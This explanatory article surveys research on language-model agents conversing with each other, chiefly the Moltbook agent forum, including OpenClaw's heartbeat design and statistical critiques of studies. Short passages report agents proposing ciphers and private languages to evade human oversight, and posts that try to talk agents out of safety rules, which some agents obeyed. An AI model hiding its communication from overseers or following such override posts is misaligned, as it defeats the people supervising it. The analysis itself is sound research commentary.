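# When language-model agents talk only to each other: what is observed and how to read it

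## What happens when language models talk only to each other?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people meet one as a chatbot, where a person writes every other message. Since 2023, researchers, companies and hobbyists have also had models talk only to each other. They have done this with pairs of models, with laboratory populations playing simple games, and, since January 2026, on Moltbook, a public forum where only AI agents are supposed to post and people are supposed only to read. Observers have reported models copying each other's choices, drifting into strange or ecstatic talk, and producing what look like religions, customs and governments. The dispute is over how much of this behavior comes from the models influencing one another and how much comes from people, training, or the design of the experiment.

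### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own has no clock. It receives a request containing text, returns more text, and keeps no record of the exchange. Apart from its training, it can draw only on the text in the current request, which engineers call the context. An agent is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program. The program assembles the context and sends it to the model, carries out any action the reply specifies (such as fetching a web page, saving a file or posting a comment), adds the result to the context, and calls the model again.

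Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The owner installs it on a computer and connects it to a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Apart from the choice of model, agents differ mainly in the contents of a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these include AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for the agent's persona and tone, and USER.md for a profile of the owner. When a new session starts, the program copies the files into the system prompt, the text that comes before everything else in the context, where they serve as the agent's standing instructions. A person usually writes them, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that the agent can edit them too.

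The agents also store their memory in files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University group that runs several of these agents, describes raw daily notes and a longer-lived file, MEMORY.md, into which the agent copies what seems worth keeping. At the start of a session, the agent reads the notes for that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. This conflicts less than it seems to with the other accounts, because the model itself retains nothing between sessions and the agent can recall earlier events only if it wrote them down. On Moltbook it may write down very little; the joining instructions include recording the time of its last visit.

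### One turn on a forum

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook in the site's first days. The owner sent the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's website. The agent followed the instructions in the file to register an account, and the owner confirmed ownership with a public post on X. The file also contained an instruction to add an item to the agent's periodic checklist: if four hours or more had passed since the last visit, fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow it.

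From then on, a timer starts each visit. OpenClaw calls this scheduled wake-up the heartbeat. In OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, it fires every thirty minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic accounts), and the program then sends the model a fixed message in place of a user's message. The message tells the agent to read its checklist and "follow it strictly", and to return a stock acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The program discards the acknowledgement. Later documentation calls the wake-up a "Proactive check" and keeps the thirty-minute default.

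The heartbeat normally runs inside the agent's main session, so the context contains the standing instructions, any notes the agent has loaded, and the earlier conversation with the owner, which is about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a full session, according to the documentation. If the owner spent the afternoon discussing consciousness with the agent, that conversation may well have influenced the evening's post, even if the owner didn't ask for one.

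Suppose four hours have passed. The model's reply asks for Moltbook's file, and the program fetches it and adds it to the model's input. The steps in the file are to check the feed, perhaps comment, and perhaps write a post. The surrounding text is warm and encouraging. A copy of Moltbook's instructions on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, includes the line "Communities need participation to thrive". The model then receives the feed, also as text, and writes a comment, perhaps agreeing with a post about forgetting everything between sessions. The program sends the comment to Moltbook, the agent records the time, and the turn ends.

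Some minutes later, a second agent's timer fires, and its feed contains the first agent's comment. The comment is now in the second model's context, along with that agent's instructions and its owner's chat, and it changes what the model is likely to write next. The second agent's reply can enter a third agent's context in the same way. Agents on a forum influence each other only through this channel. They can't see each other's files or know for certain which model or person is behind a name.

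Agents' schedules and checklists vary, and they affect what the agents do. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook, woke them every twenty minutes, and had them follow a seven-step written routine, for roughly 400 sessions per agent in a week. The first step told each agent to reply to any comments on its posts, so what might have looked like attentiveness was the agents following an instruction. Timers don't fully explain when agents post, however. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that Moltbook's four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in the actual timing of posts. Owners can change the interval or tell an agent to post at any time.

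### Before Moltbook

The best-known early experiment is the simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). It had 25 characters, each with a one-paragraph description written by the researchers and a running record of what it had seen and heard. The researchers made one character want to hold a Valentine's Day party and another want to run for mayor. After two simulated days, thirteen characters, including the host, knew about the party, and eight knew about the candidacy. Five of the twelve guests who had heard about the party came. In interviews, three of the other seven said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to come. The researchers also traced every claim of knowledge back to a conversation in the character's memory record and found that none were invented. Nobody can do this check on an open forum, where the agents'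 records are on their owners' machines. The researchers also noticed that the characters were too agreeable. The host rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it did not suit her character, and the researchers suspected that this came from the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant.

Chirper.ai extended the idea from a town of 25 agents to a public site resembling X, on which every account is an agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of its agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents began with a short backstory, and the software repeatedly prompted each one to pick an action from a menu: post, reply, like, follow or search. Over the months, the agents' posts moved away from their backstories, and agents connected by a follow grew more alike, with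 similarity rising about sixfold in a year. The rise also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. It is consistent with social influence, as Hashemi and Macy say, but it would also appear if all the agents were converging on the same few topics regardless of whom they followed. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same months would help to distinguish these explanations.

In 2024 Andy Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms project set two instances of Claude talking to each other and put the transcripts online. According to Know Your Meme, observers had noticed by March of that year that the conversations kept converging on particular themes. Press coverage was less restrained, and *Claude AI broke the 4th wall and asked for help* (Çıtak, 2024) ran under the line "They are alive!" In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, which listed more than 2.8 million registered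 agents by early March. An early study of Moltbook, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), found that agents interacted a great deal but barely adapted to one another, which is nearly the opposite of the Chirper result.

### Three settings and their limits

The simplest arrangement joins two models in a loop, so that each one's reply becomes the other's next message. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this with two instances of Claude Opus 4, using open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom", according to Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*. An experimenter can read the entire transcript, run the same opening a hundred times and swap one model for another, so a loop is a good way to find out how a particular model's habits develop without outside input. Usually the models repeat themselves in ever grander language,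 as *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* observes. Such a transcript shows very little about groups, because a pair has no majority and no newcomers, and two copies of one model hardly count as separate participants.

Laboratory populations are again groups, but with little free conversation. In a naming game, for example, software pairs up agents in each round. Each agent picks a name from a short list and scores if its partner picked the same one. Unlike in an open forum, the researcher controls every word of every context, can count the outcomes, and can run each agent alone to get a baseline of what it chooses when it cannot see the others.

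The weakness of such games is that models may have read about them. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when a population of agents settles on a shared name, the cause may be "prosaic mirroring of model training data" rather than a spontaneous convention. It compares the agents to economics students, who are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The experimenters' response, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), cites collective bias, a preference that appears in the whole population though single agents do not show it. The strength and direction of that bias differ from model to model, which the reply takes as a sign of real group dynamics. This variation is evidence against a single memorised answer to the game, but weaker evidence against training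 as a cause more generally, since different models have had different training. The contrast between agents alone and agents together is better evidence for group dynamics.

An open forum shows things nobody thought to put in an experiment, including thousands of owners, a mix of models, months of activity, spam, jokes and fraud. Of the three settings, it is the only one that resembles how people really use agents, but it is also the one where an observer knows least about any given message. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the configuration files are on private machines and cannot be reached from Moltbook. A researcher who reads a startling post therefore cannot check what the agent's owner told it to be. The researcher also cannot rerun the week with one thing changed.

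### Rival explanations

The terms "collective behaviour", "emergent" and "coordination" cause much of the confusion in this field. Collective behaviour is any pattern in a group, whatever its cause. For example, everyone on a street may open an umbrella when it starts to rain, without anyone copying anyone else. A pattern is emergent if nobody specified it and the members do not show it on their own, like a traffic jam that forms on a busy motorway without an accident. Coordination is narrower, because it requires agents to adjust to what others do or say in a way that serves a shared or compatible aim, as two people do when they carry a sofa downstairs. The Valentine's party involved coordination, since guests heard about a time and place and went there. It was only partly emergent, because the researchers had supplied the wish for a party.

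Suppose that in one evening, forty agents on a forum write that they want a channel their owners cannot read. (Moltbook had posts like this, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that several appear to have been promoting commercial services.) There are five possible explanations.

- Human authorship: people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.
- Role play: the context describes a society of machines under human observation, and the models wrote what characters in that scene would say.
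- Shared training: the agents run on a handful of models that learned from much the same text, so they produced the same idea independently.
- Artefact of the setup: the platform's checklist suggested the topic to everyone, or the method of collecting posts counted copies as separate voices.
- Coordination: the agents read one another's posts and adjusted their own in pursuit of a private channel.

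Several of these explanations can be true of the same forty posts. One person might write the first, and models playing a role might write the next thirty. Different observers have favoured different explanations. Gal Nagli, a security researcher who found that he could edit any post on Moltbook, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one. The programmer Simon Willison said in an interview, which he quotes on his own site, that the bots "just play out science fiction scenarios". His explanation combines role play with shared training, since the models were trained on science fiction novels.

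A conversation "without human participants" is one in which no person takes a turn, but people still shape it. People wrote the backstories on Chirper.ai, the opening words for the two Claudes and the menu of choices in the naming game. On Moltbook, this influence is sometimes large enough to measure. Around 1 March 2026, the site replaced the checklist that its agents fetch, and the new version told them not to post just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616, a drop of 48 percent. They attribute the whole drop to that instruction, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they had only four days of data from after the change and the new checklist differed from the old one in several other ways.

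## What did the agents do on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts. Other agents vote posts up or down, comment on them and reply to one another's comments, so discussions branch. Votes earn the author "karma" and help to set the order of the feed. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT appeared alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800 percent in a day. On 10 March, Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs.

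Moltbook grew abruptly in late January. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 posts on 28 January, 351 on the 29th, 6,565 on the 30th and 37,420 on the 31st. On the evening of the 30th, agents created 6,985 submolts in a single hour. Most of the 12,209 submolts that existed by the end of the month seem to have stayed empty, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts in only 5,400 submolts over the site's first forty days.

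The often-quoted millions of agents on Moltbook are registered accounts. On 6 June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook from its creation to 6 October, with 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments. It reports that 184,909 agents had posted or commented at least once. The paper gives this as about 12 percent of registrations, based on an early count of 1.5 million, but it is about 6 percent of the June count. A program could register an agent with a single request, and the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the first 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each.

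### What the agents wrote

The best-known product of Moltbook is Crustafarianism, a religion with five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a doctrine that consciousness is a kind of molting. Believers hope to preserve their memory by backing up SOUL.md, their persona file. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied the site's first nine days and found 50 religious submolts, of which this was the most notable. It had 51 subscribers and 153 of the site's 137,485 posts. Some of the other religions were advertisements. The Church of MEOWL, which Jiang and colleagues quote, promised that "When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared", where "holders" meant people or agents who owned its token.

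Manifestos against humanity drew more attention. An agent named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence and received 2,966 comments. Such hostility was rare. Zhang and colleagues used a keyword count and found 13,644 posts favorable to humans and 646 against them, a ratio of 21 to 1. This method can't detect irony, and the researchers note that much of the hostile material was satire.

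Some agents declared themselves rulers. Early on 31 January, an account called Shellraiser posted a mock coronation speech, and within minutes a rival announced "I Am KingMolt". Tokens under both names were soon for sale. Another agent mocked KingMolt, suggesting that he might reign over "the copium reserves". Most of the ten most upvoted posts in Jiang and colleagues' data were about kingship or tokens, and seven of the ten were also among the ten most downvoted.

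TechCrunch also reported on a viral post in which an agent urged others to devise their own encrypted language. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft et al., 2026) later analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, some to save tokens and some to evade oversight. One of these languages, Symbiotica, was a cipher made of glyphs with hidden strings of bits. Proposing a language is much easier than getting others to use it, and these posts are a very small share of the millions on the site. People could also post through an agent's account, so agents may not have written the viral posts.

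Consciousness was a much more common subject. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped 106,136 English posts by their titles and placed 31 percent under consciousness and identity. One quoted post begins, "Every morning I wake up with no memories". This is a fair technical description of an agent that starts each session by reading its own notes. Jiang and colleagues, who labeled each post only by its main purpose, put 11 percent under identity and another 20 percent under abstract opinion on other matters. These two categories also total 31 percent, so the studies differ mostly in what they count as consciousness and identity.

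Most of the remaining posts were routine. In the first days, socializing was the largest category, at 32 percent of posts. A typical one was "Another check-in from the main session! Happy to be here!" Agents also reported that a request to the site had failed with error 401, offered fixes for scheduled jobs, advertised tools, and published test messages. An owner who wanted a working assistant would have asked for the fixes to scheduled jobs, though Li, Ma and colleagues interpret those posts as signs of a survival instinct.

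Over a longer period, the most common kind of post may have been an automated command to mint cryptocurrency tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that one submolt, m/general, held 63.4 percent of all posts up to 9 March, and that 64.1 percent of the posts in it were these commands. Multiplying the two figures gives about 41 percent of all posts on the site. Post counts that include these commands therefore largely reflect the output of a few scripts.

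### Why the vote counts mislead

Reports about Moltbook often picked out posts by their upvotes, which were unreliable. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the top post was "NUCLEAR WAR", with 730,718 upvotes, although only about 27,000 agents appear there. Silent accounts could have voted too, but a flaw in the voting system is a simpler explanation. A post called "The Scoreboard is Fake" described such a flaw and included code that sent fifty votes at once. In the collection of Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers the same days and five more weeks, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The site had probably corrected its totals or removed the posts before the second collection was made.

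Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored six times as high as ordinary posts (309 points against 51 on average), and conclude that the ranking system amplified them. But the four highest-scoring posts, all of which they class as attacks, total about 2.77 million points. Averaged over all 15,915 posts and comments that the researchers flagged, those four alone would add 174 points to the average. The gap in comments was smaller, with an average of 8.0 on attack posts and 3.8 on ordinary ones.

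The replies to attacks are more informative than the scores. About 7.5 percent of replies warned others or reported the post, 4.9 percent complied, and 17 percent discussed the attack as philosophy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be thoughtful in conversation makes it treat hostile text as interesting.

### How topics and tone changed

The first posts were almost all greetings. Socializing fell from 61.5 percent of posts on 28 January to 31.8 percent on the 31st, while opinion, trade and promotion grew. Jiang and colleagues use entropy to measure how widely posts were spread across their nine categories. Entropy is zero when every post falls into one category and 3.17 when posts divide evenly among all nine. They found that it rose from 0 to 2.55 in five days, and they compare this change to the life cycle of an early human community. A less dramatic reading is that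 nearly every agent introduced itself in its first post, and by the 31st a smaller share of posts were first posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later applied the same categories to a filtered set of 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments.

| Label | Posts to 31 January (Jiang and colleagues) | Posts and comments to 9 March (Zerhoudi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 32.4% | 8.2% |
| Viewpoint | 20.3% | 21.4% |
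| Technology | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Identity | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| Promotion | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Economics | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Politics | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 7.2% |

The fall in greetings is large enough to believe, but the apparent fall in safety is harder to interpret because the two teams labelled the texts differently. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each post. The later team compared each text numerically with labelled examples, and most of its items were comments. Some of the change from 73 to 39 percent "safe" could therefore come from the method. In both studies, the risk varied by subject. In the early data, 93 percent of technology posts were safe, compared with 40 percent of political ones, and posts about money had the highest share of outright scams and thefts.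 In the later study, ten accounts produced a fifth of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items.

In Jiang and colleagues' dataset, about 61 percent of all harmful posts appeared in a single hour, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January. In that hour, 4,995 posts were harmful, or 66.7 percent of those posted. Jiang and colleagues found that busier hours were generally more harmful (a correlation of 0.77), and they compare this to the loss of individual judgment in a human crowd. But a tenth of all posts in the dataset, 4,535, are near-identical posts by one agent, Hackerclaw, on the theme "AI Agents United – No more humans", often less than ten seconds apart. If many of these fell in the peak hour, a single script rather than crowd behavior would explain much of the spike.

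Average sentiment, a score for how positive a text sounds, also fell early. Zhang and colleagues found that it dropped from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours, and they compare this to newcomers swamping an established internet community. The shrinking share of greetings would produce some of that drop even without any agent writing more negatively. In the data of Li, Ma and colleagues, 56 percent of posts in the category that includes greetings were positive, against 14 percent of posts about consciousness.

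After the first days, the tone was usually neutral. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts received many more replies than others, but most of those replies were neutral, and the researchers found little evidence that negativity carried over from one day to the next. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) attributes the mild tone to alignment training, which teaches a model to be polite and helpful. That is plausible, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agreeable tone persisted through every change to the site's instructions during the forty days they studied.

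It is less clear whether the submolts ever became real communities of interest. Li, Ma and colleagues found that 73 percent of posts in the philosophy submolt concerned consciousness and identity, and 70 percent of those in the trading submolt concerned markets. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who had five more weeks of data, found that 92.5 percent of the 863 submolts with more than a handful of posts contained nearly every topic. The chess submolt, for example, had posts on every topic except chess. The submolts may have lost their focus as the site grew, or the difference may come from how the two studies sorted posts. Analyzing both periods with one method would show which explanation is right.

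### Eight months of activity

De Marzo and colleagues have the longest record of activity on Moltbook. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. In early October, a small population was producing most of the text. The site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

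The researchers first removed threads that spam bots had flooded. They excluded a post if fewer than half of its comments were distinct, or if it had fewer than one distinct author for every five comments. This removed 0.8 percent of posts but about 10 million comments, around half of all comments collected.

The remaining data are heavy-tailed, meaning that most items are small but very large ones occur far more often than a bell curve would allow. Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law, in which the frequency of a size x is proportional to 1/x^a. For comments per post, the fitted exponent a is 2.22. Under that law, about one in 17 posts with at least 100 comments would have at least 1,000. The exponents reported for people on Reddit, 1.7 to 1.9, would give between one in five and one in eight, so giant discussions are rarer on Moltbook. The power law is only an approximation,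 and it fits cleanly only in the launch period. Over the full eight months, a lognormal curve, which bends downward at the largest sizes, describes the tail better. Posts per submolt and subscribers per submolt are also heavy-tailed, with exponents of 1.54 and 2.40.

#### Upvotes lag behind comments

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on average. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about 6.2 times as many upvotes on average. Upvotes per comment therefore fall by about 38 percent with each tenfold increase in comments.

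De Marzo and colleagues tried to explain this away in four ways.

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes are only 0.31 percent of all votes, and subtracting them leaves the exponent at 0.79.
- Votes might follow the author's standing. Authors with more karma and followers do get more upvotes, but the exponent stays below 1 whether the researchers look at authors of low, middle or high standing.
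- Upvotes might arrive early and stop while comments keep coming. In fact nearly all of both arrive within a day, and when the researchers compared posts of equal age, the exponent was even lower, about 0.67.
- Big threads might be arguments, which attract replies without approval. Yet threads with more agreement had slightly lower exponents than threads with more disagreement.

The cause is not known. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the general gap between commenting and voting to the checklist that agents fetched from the site, which included commenting but did not include voting until about 1 March. This can explain why upvotes were scarce, but scarcity alone would reduce upvotes by the same proportion at every discussion size and leave the exponent at 1. The pattern also lasted for months after voting was added to the checklist. Another possible cause is repeat commenting. An agent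 can comment on the same post many times but is supposed to upvote it only once, so if repeat comments make up a greater share of larger discussions, comments would increase faster than upvotes. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would test this.

#### Threads grow wider, and attention fades

Most new comments on Moltbook reply to the original post rather than to other comments, so discussions grow much wider than they grow deep. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three deep and rarely exceeds seven. Depth grows roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1 and width as the power 1.1, so a discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 1.3 times deeper but more than twelve times wider.

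Other studies describe even flatter threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 percent of threads with any comments, no comment received a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2 percent of theirs were completely flat. The figures are compatible because the first includes the many threads with only one or two comments, which have little chance to branch, while the second covers only larger threads over a longer period and excludes spam.

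De Marzo and colleagues tracked attention to a post by measuring the percentage by which its comment count grows each half hour. This percentage falls roughly as one divided by the post's age. If a post gains 10 percent more comments in a half hour when it is one hour old, it will gain about 1 percent in a half hour when it is ten hours old, or 0.6 percent using the fitted exponent of 1.23 instead of 1. Earlier researchers found a similar decay on Twitter. On Moltbook the curve was nearly the same for posts from each of seven months, so the decay, unlike the clean power law in comments, was not specific to the launch.

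### Few exchanges go both ways

Most interaction between agents went one way, whereas one would expect agents that were forming relationships to answer each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 1.15 million links in which one agent had commented on or replied to another, and only 3.3 percent had a link in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues report 4.1 percent for the first nine days. Li, Ma and colleagues, who built their network from English posts with identifiable authors, report 12.9 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 30 to 60 percent in human online communities and 22 percent on Twitter. The Twitter figure, however, is for accounts that follow each other, and following takes much less effort than replying.

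An average like this could be low because a few accounts comment on everyone. In the network of Li, Ma and colleagues, one agent sent or received 16,879 of the 209,504 links. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested for this with a snapshot of 17,417 agents from 2 February. They shuffled the links at random while keeping the number that each agent sent and received. Among groups of three agents, patterns with mutual replies were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones. A few very active or popular accounts therefore don't fully explain the one-sidedness.

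Over forty days, 59.6 percent of posts received no comments, and 91.4 percent of authors whose posts drew comments never wrote in their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the site as "form without function". Zhang and colleagues describe an "illusion of sociality", in which the agents write the way members of a society do but with little of the exchange that holds a society together. As evidence, they note that the quarter of agents who wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38 percent fewer partners than the quarter just below them. *The Moltbook Files* comes to a similar conclusion and compares the site to a blog aggregator.

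Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the silence depended heavily on the site's settings. Until 5 February, 90.1 percent of posts got at least one comment. Then the site told agents to check in every thirty minutes instead of every few hours, posts increased faster than comments, and the share fell to 32 percent. Until about 1 March, the checklist for agents also had no step for checking replies to their own posts. Making that step the first priority did not raise participation by agents who posted in the four days of data that followed, but four days is a short trial.

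The tests of what comments contain are also weak. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a typical first comment, posted after 55 seconds, comes too quickly for an agent to have read the post and written a reply. But a language model can do both in a few seconds, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They also report that a comment and its post share very little vocabulary, giving the overlap as 0.69 percent in one passage of the paper and 3.2 percent in another. The measure divides the number of different words the two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined, so a short reply to a long post always scores low. A comment of 20 different words, all taken from a post with 100, would score only 20 percent. A score of 3 percent is hard to interpret without the same figure for human replies.

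Duplicated text is firmer evidence because it needs no comparison with people. Zhang and colleagues found an identical token-minting command posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and 13.7 percent of agents shared name patterns, hours of activity or text in ways that suggested a common operator. The repeated command almost certainly did not arise by chance, though matching names and hours could have. Accounts that share an operator inflate every count of agents, posts and links because they are not independent participants.

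### What human-like curves can show

De Marzo and colleagues emphasise the patterns Moltbook shares with human platforms: heavy tails, fading attention, and direct replies that grow in proportion to the size of a discussion. They conclude that AI agents may show complex emergent behavior similar to that of human groups. This describes the curves correctly, but we can't tell from them whether anything like human social life produced them, because much simpler processes give the same shapes.

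Suppose a program adds items to a forum one at a time. Each item is either a new post or a comment on an existing post, which the program chooses with probability proportional to the current size of its thread. The program ignores what posts say and who wrote them. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon showed that this kind of rule produces a distribution of thread sizes with a power-law tail. Its exponent is 1 + 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of items that are new posts. On Moltbook, 4.2 million of 23.8 million items were posts, so a is about 0.18 and the predicted exponent is 2.2, or about 2.4 if spam comments are excluded. The measured exponent is 2.22.

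The close match is partly luck, because the rule ignores fading attention, and a lognormal curve fits the real tail better. But the rule does show that a tendency for busy posts to get busier is enough to produce a heavy tail, and a feed that ranks posts by votes can create that tendency. Fading attention could likewise result from the order of the list. If posts arrive at a steady rate and the newest appears at the top, a post's position is proportional to its age. If readers also choose the tenth post a tenth as often as the first, and so on down the list, attention falls as one divided by age, whether the readers are people or agents.

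Moltbook has Reddit's design, which may explain similarities between the two. The differences are more informative because they are harder to explain by the design. On Moltbook, upvotes lag behind comments and long threads barely deepen. Both patterns differ from the human one, and both remain in eight months of data with the flooded threads removed.

There is direct evidence that a simple rule can account for much of what real agents do as a group. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines thousands of agents that discovered a small public wiki in June 2026 and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Unlike Moltbook's record, the wiki's preserves what each agent could see before it wrote. Three models of copying, each with one adjustable number,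 reproduced the heavy tail in the number of agents per page, how often particular fragments appeared in the agents' names, and the tendency of pages to be internally uniform but different from one another. The result means that an agent can help produce such a group pattern by repeating what is in front of it, without taking account of who wrote it. The pattern is still not an illusion, because copying is a form of influence between agents.

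## How much of it did people write?

Counts of posts and replies on Moltbook describe agents only if agents wrote them, and in its first days the site could not check this. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, describes a misconfigured database that let anyone post as any agent or rewrite existing posts. Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix came at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Crustafarianism and KingMolt's coronation both predate that fix, and the exposed data included KingMolt's credentials. Wiz showed that people could impersonate agents, but not how often they did.

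Owners can post by hand as their own agents without exploiting the flaw, because they hold the agents' credentials. A Wired journalist did this in early February by copying the commands meant for agents.

The typical owner on the site probably ran one agent, and most of the 1.5 million accounts were probably registrations that nobody used. Wiz counted 17,000 owners for those accounts and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but that average is misleading. According to Neowin, Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered more than 400,000 accounts, over a quarter of the total, to show that nothing prevented it. Zerhoudi and colleagues later examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents and found only eight with more than one agent. They also say there were no bot farms, but their data can't establish that, because one person could have opened many of the X accounts, about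 71 percent of which had neither a picture nor a biography.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his finding that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart picked these screenshots because they had spread widely, so they are evidence about what people shared but only weak evidence about the rest of Moltbook.

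### Telling people from timers

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement across the whole site. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts, which is their standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare how evenly accounts post, even if one posts hourly and another daily.

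Suppose an agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.2, 11, 0.3 and 4.5 hours. The mean is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.4, so the coefficient is about 1.1.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. The first version of the paper, dated 7 February, classed 26.5 percent of accounts as autonomous, 36.7 percent as mixed and 36.8 percent as human-influenced. The second version, dated five days later, gave quite different shares.

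| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 5 February | 10 February |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The higher minimum number of posts probably mattered too. An account with three posts has only two intervals between them. If accounts posted at random times, 35 to 50 percent of those with three posts would score below 0.5 by luck alone, depending on whether one uses the sample or population standard deviation. With five posts, 13 to 20 percent would. Some accounts may have counted as "autonomous" in the first version only because they had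 few posts.

### Why a machine can look irregular

Over a long history, random posting gives a coefficient of variation near 1, because the gaps between randomly timed events have a standard deviation equal to their mean. An agent that reacts whenever something relevant appears in its feed could post this way with no person involved, and its coefficient would be at Li's boundary for human influence.

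Even an agent on a strict timer will often fall outside the autonomous group, because Moltbook's checklist made posting optional. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts on each visit with probability p. Its coefficient is then √(1 − p). If it posts on half its visits, the coefficient is 0.71, which Li would class as mixed. It must post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5 and count as autonomous.

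Scores above 1 require some unusually long gaps, but these have ordinary causes. The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, replies to Li that an agent may stop posting because its owner shut the laptop or ran out of paid tokens, and may run off schedule because someone mentioned it. An agent that posts every half hour for twelve hours, then stops for twelve hours while the laptop sleeps, scores about 2.3. Moltbook also caused some irregularity when it changed the check-in interval from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted on time for forty hours under each schedule would score about 1.2.

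Data from real accounts confirm that machines can act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the hundred busiest accounts still active in March, counting comments as well as posts, and 99 were irregular by the researchers' own cut-off of 0.7. These accounts were plainly automated. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them. Software that works in bursts and then sits idle produces very uneven intervals.

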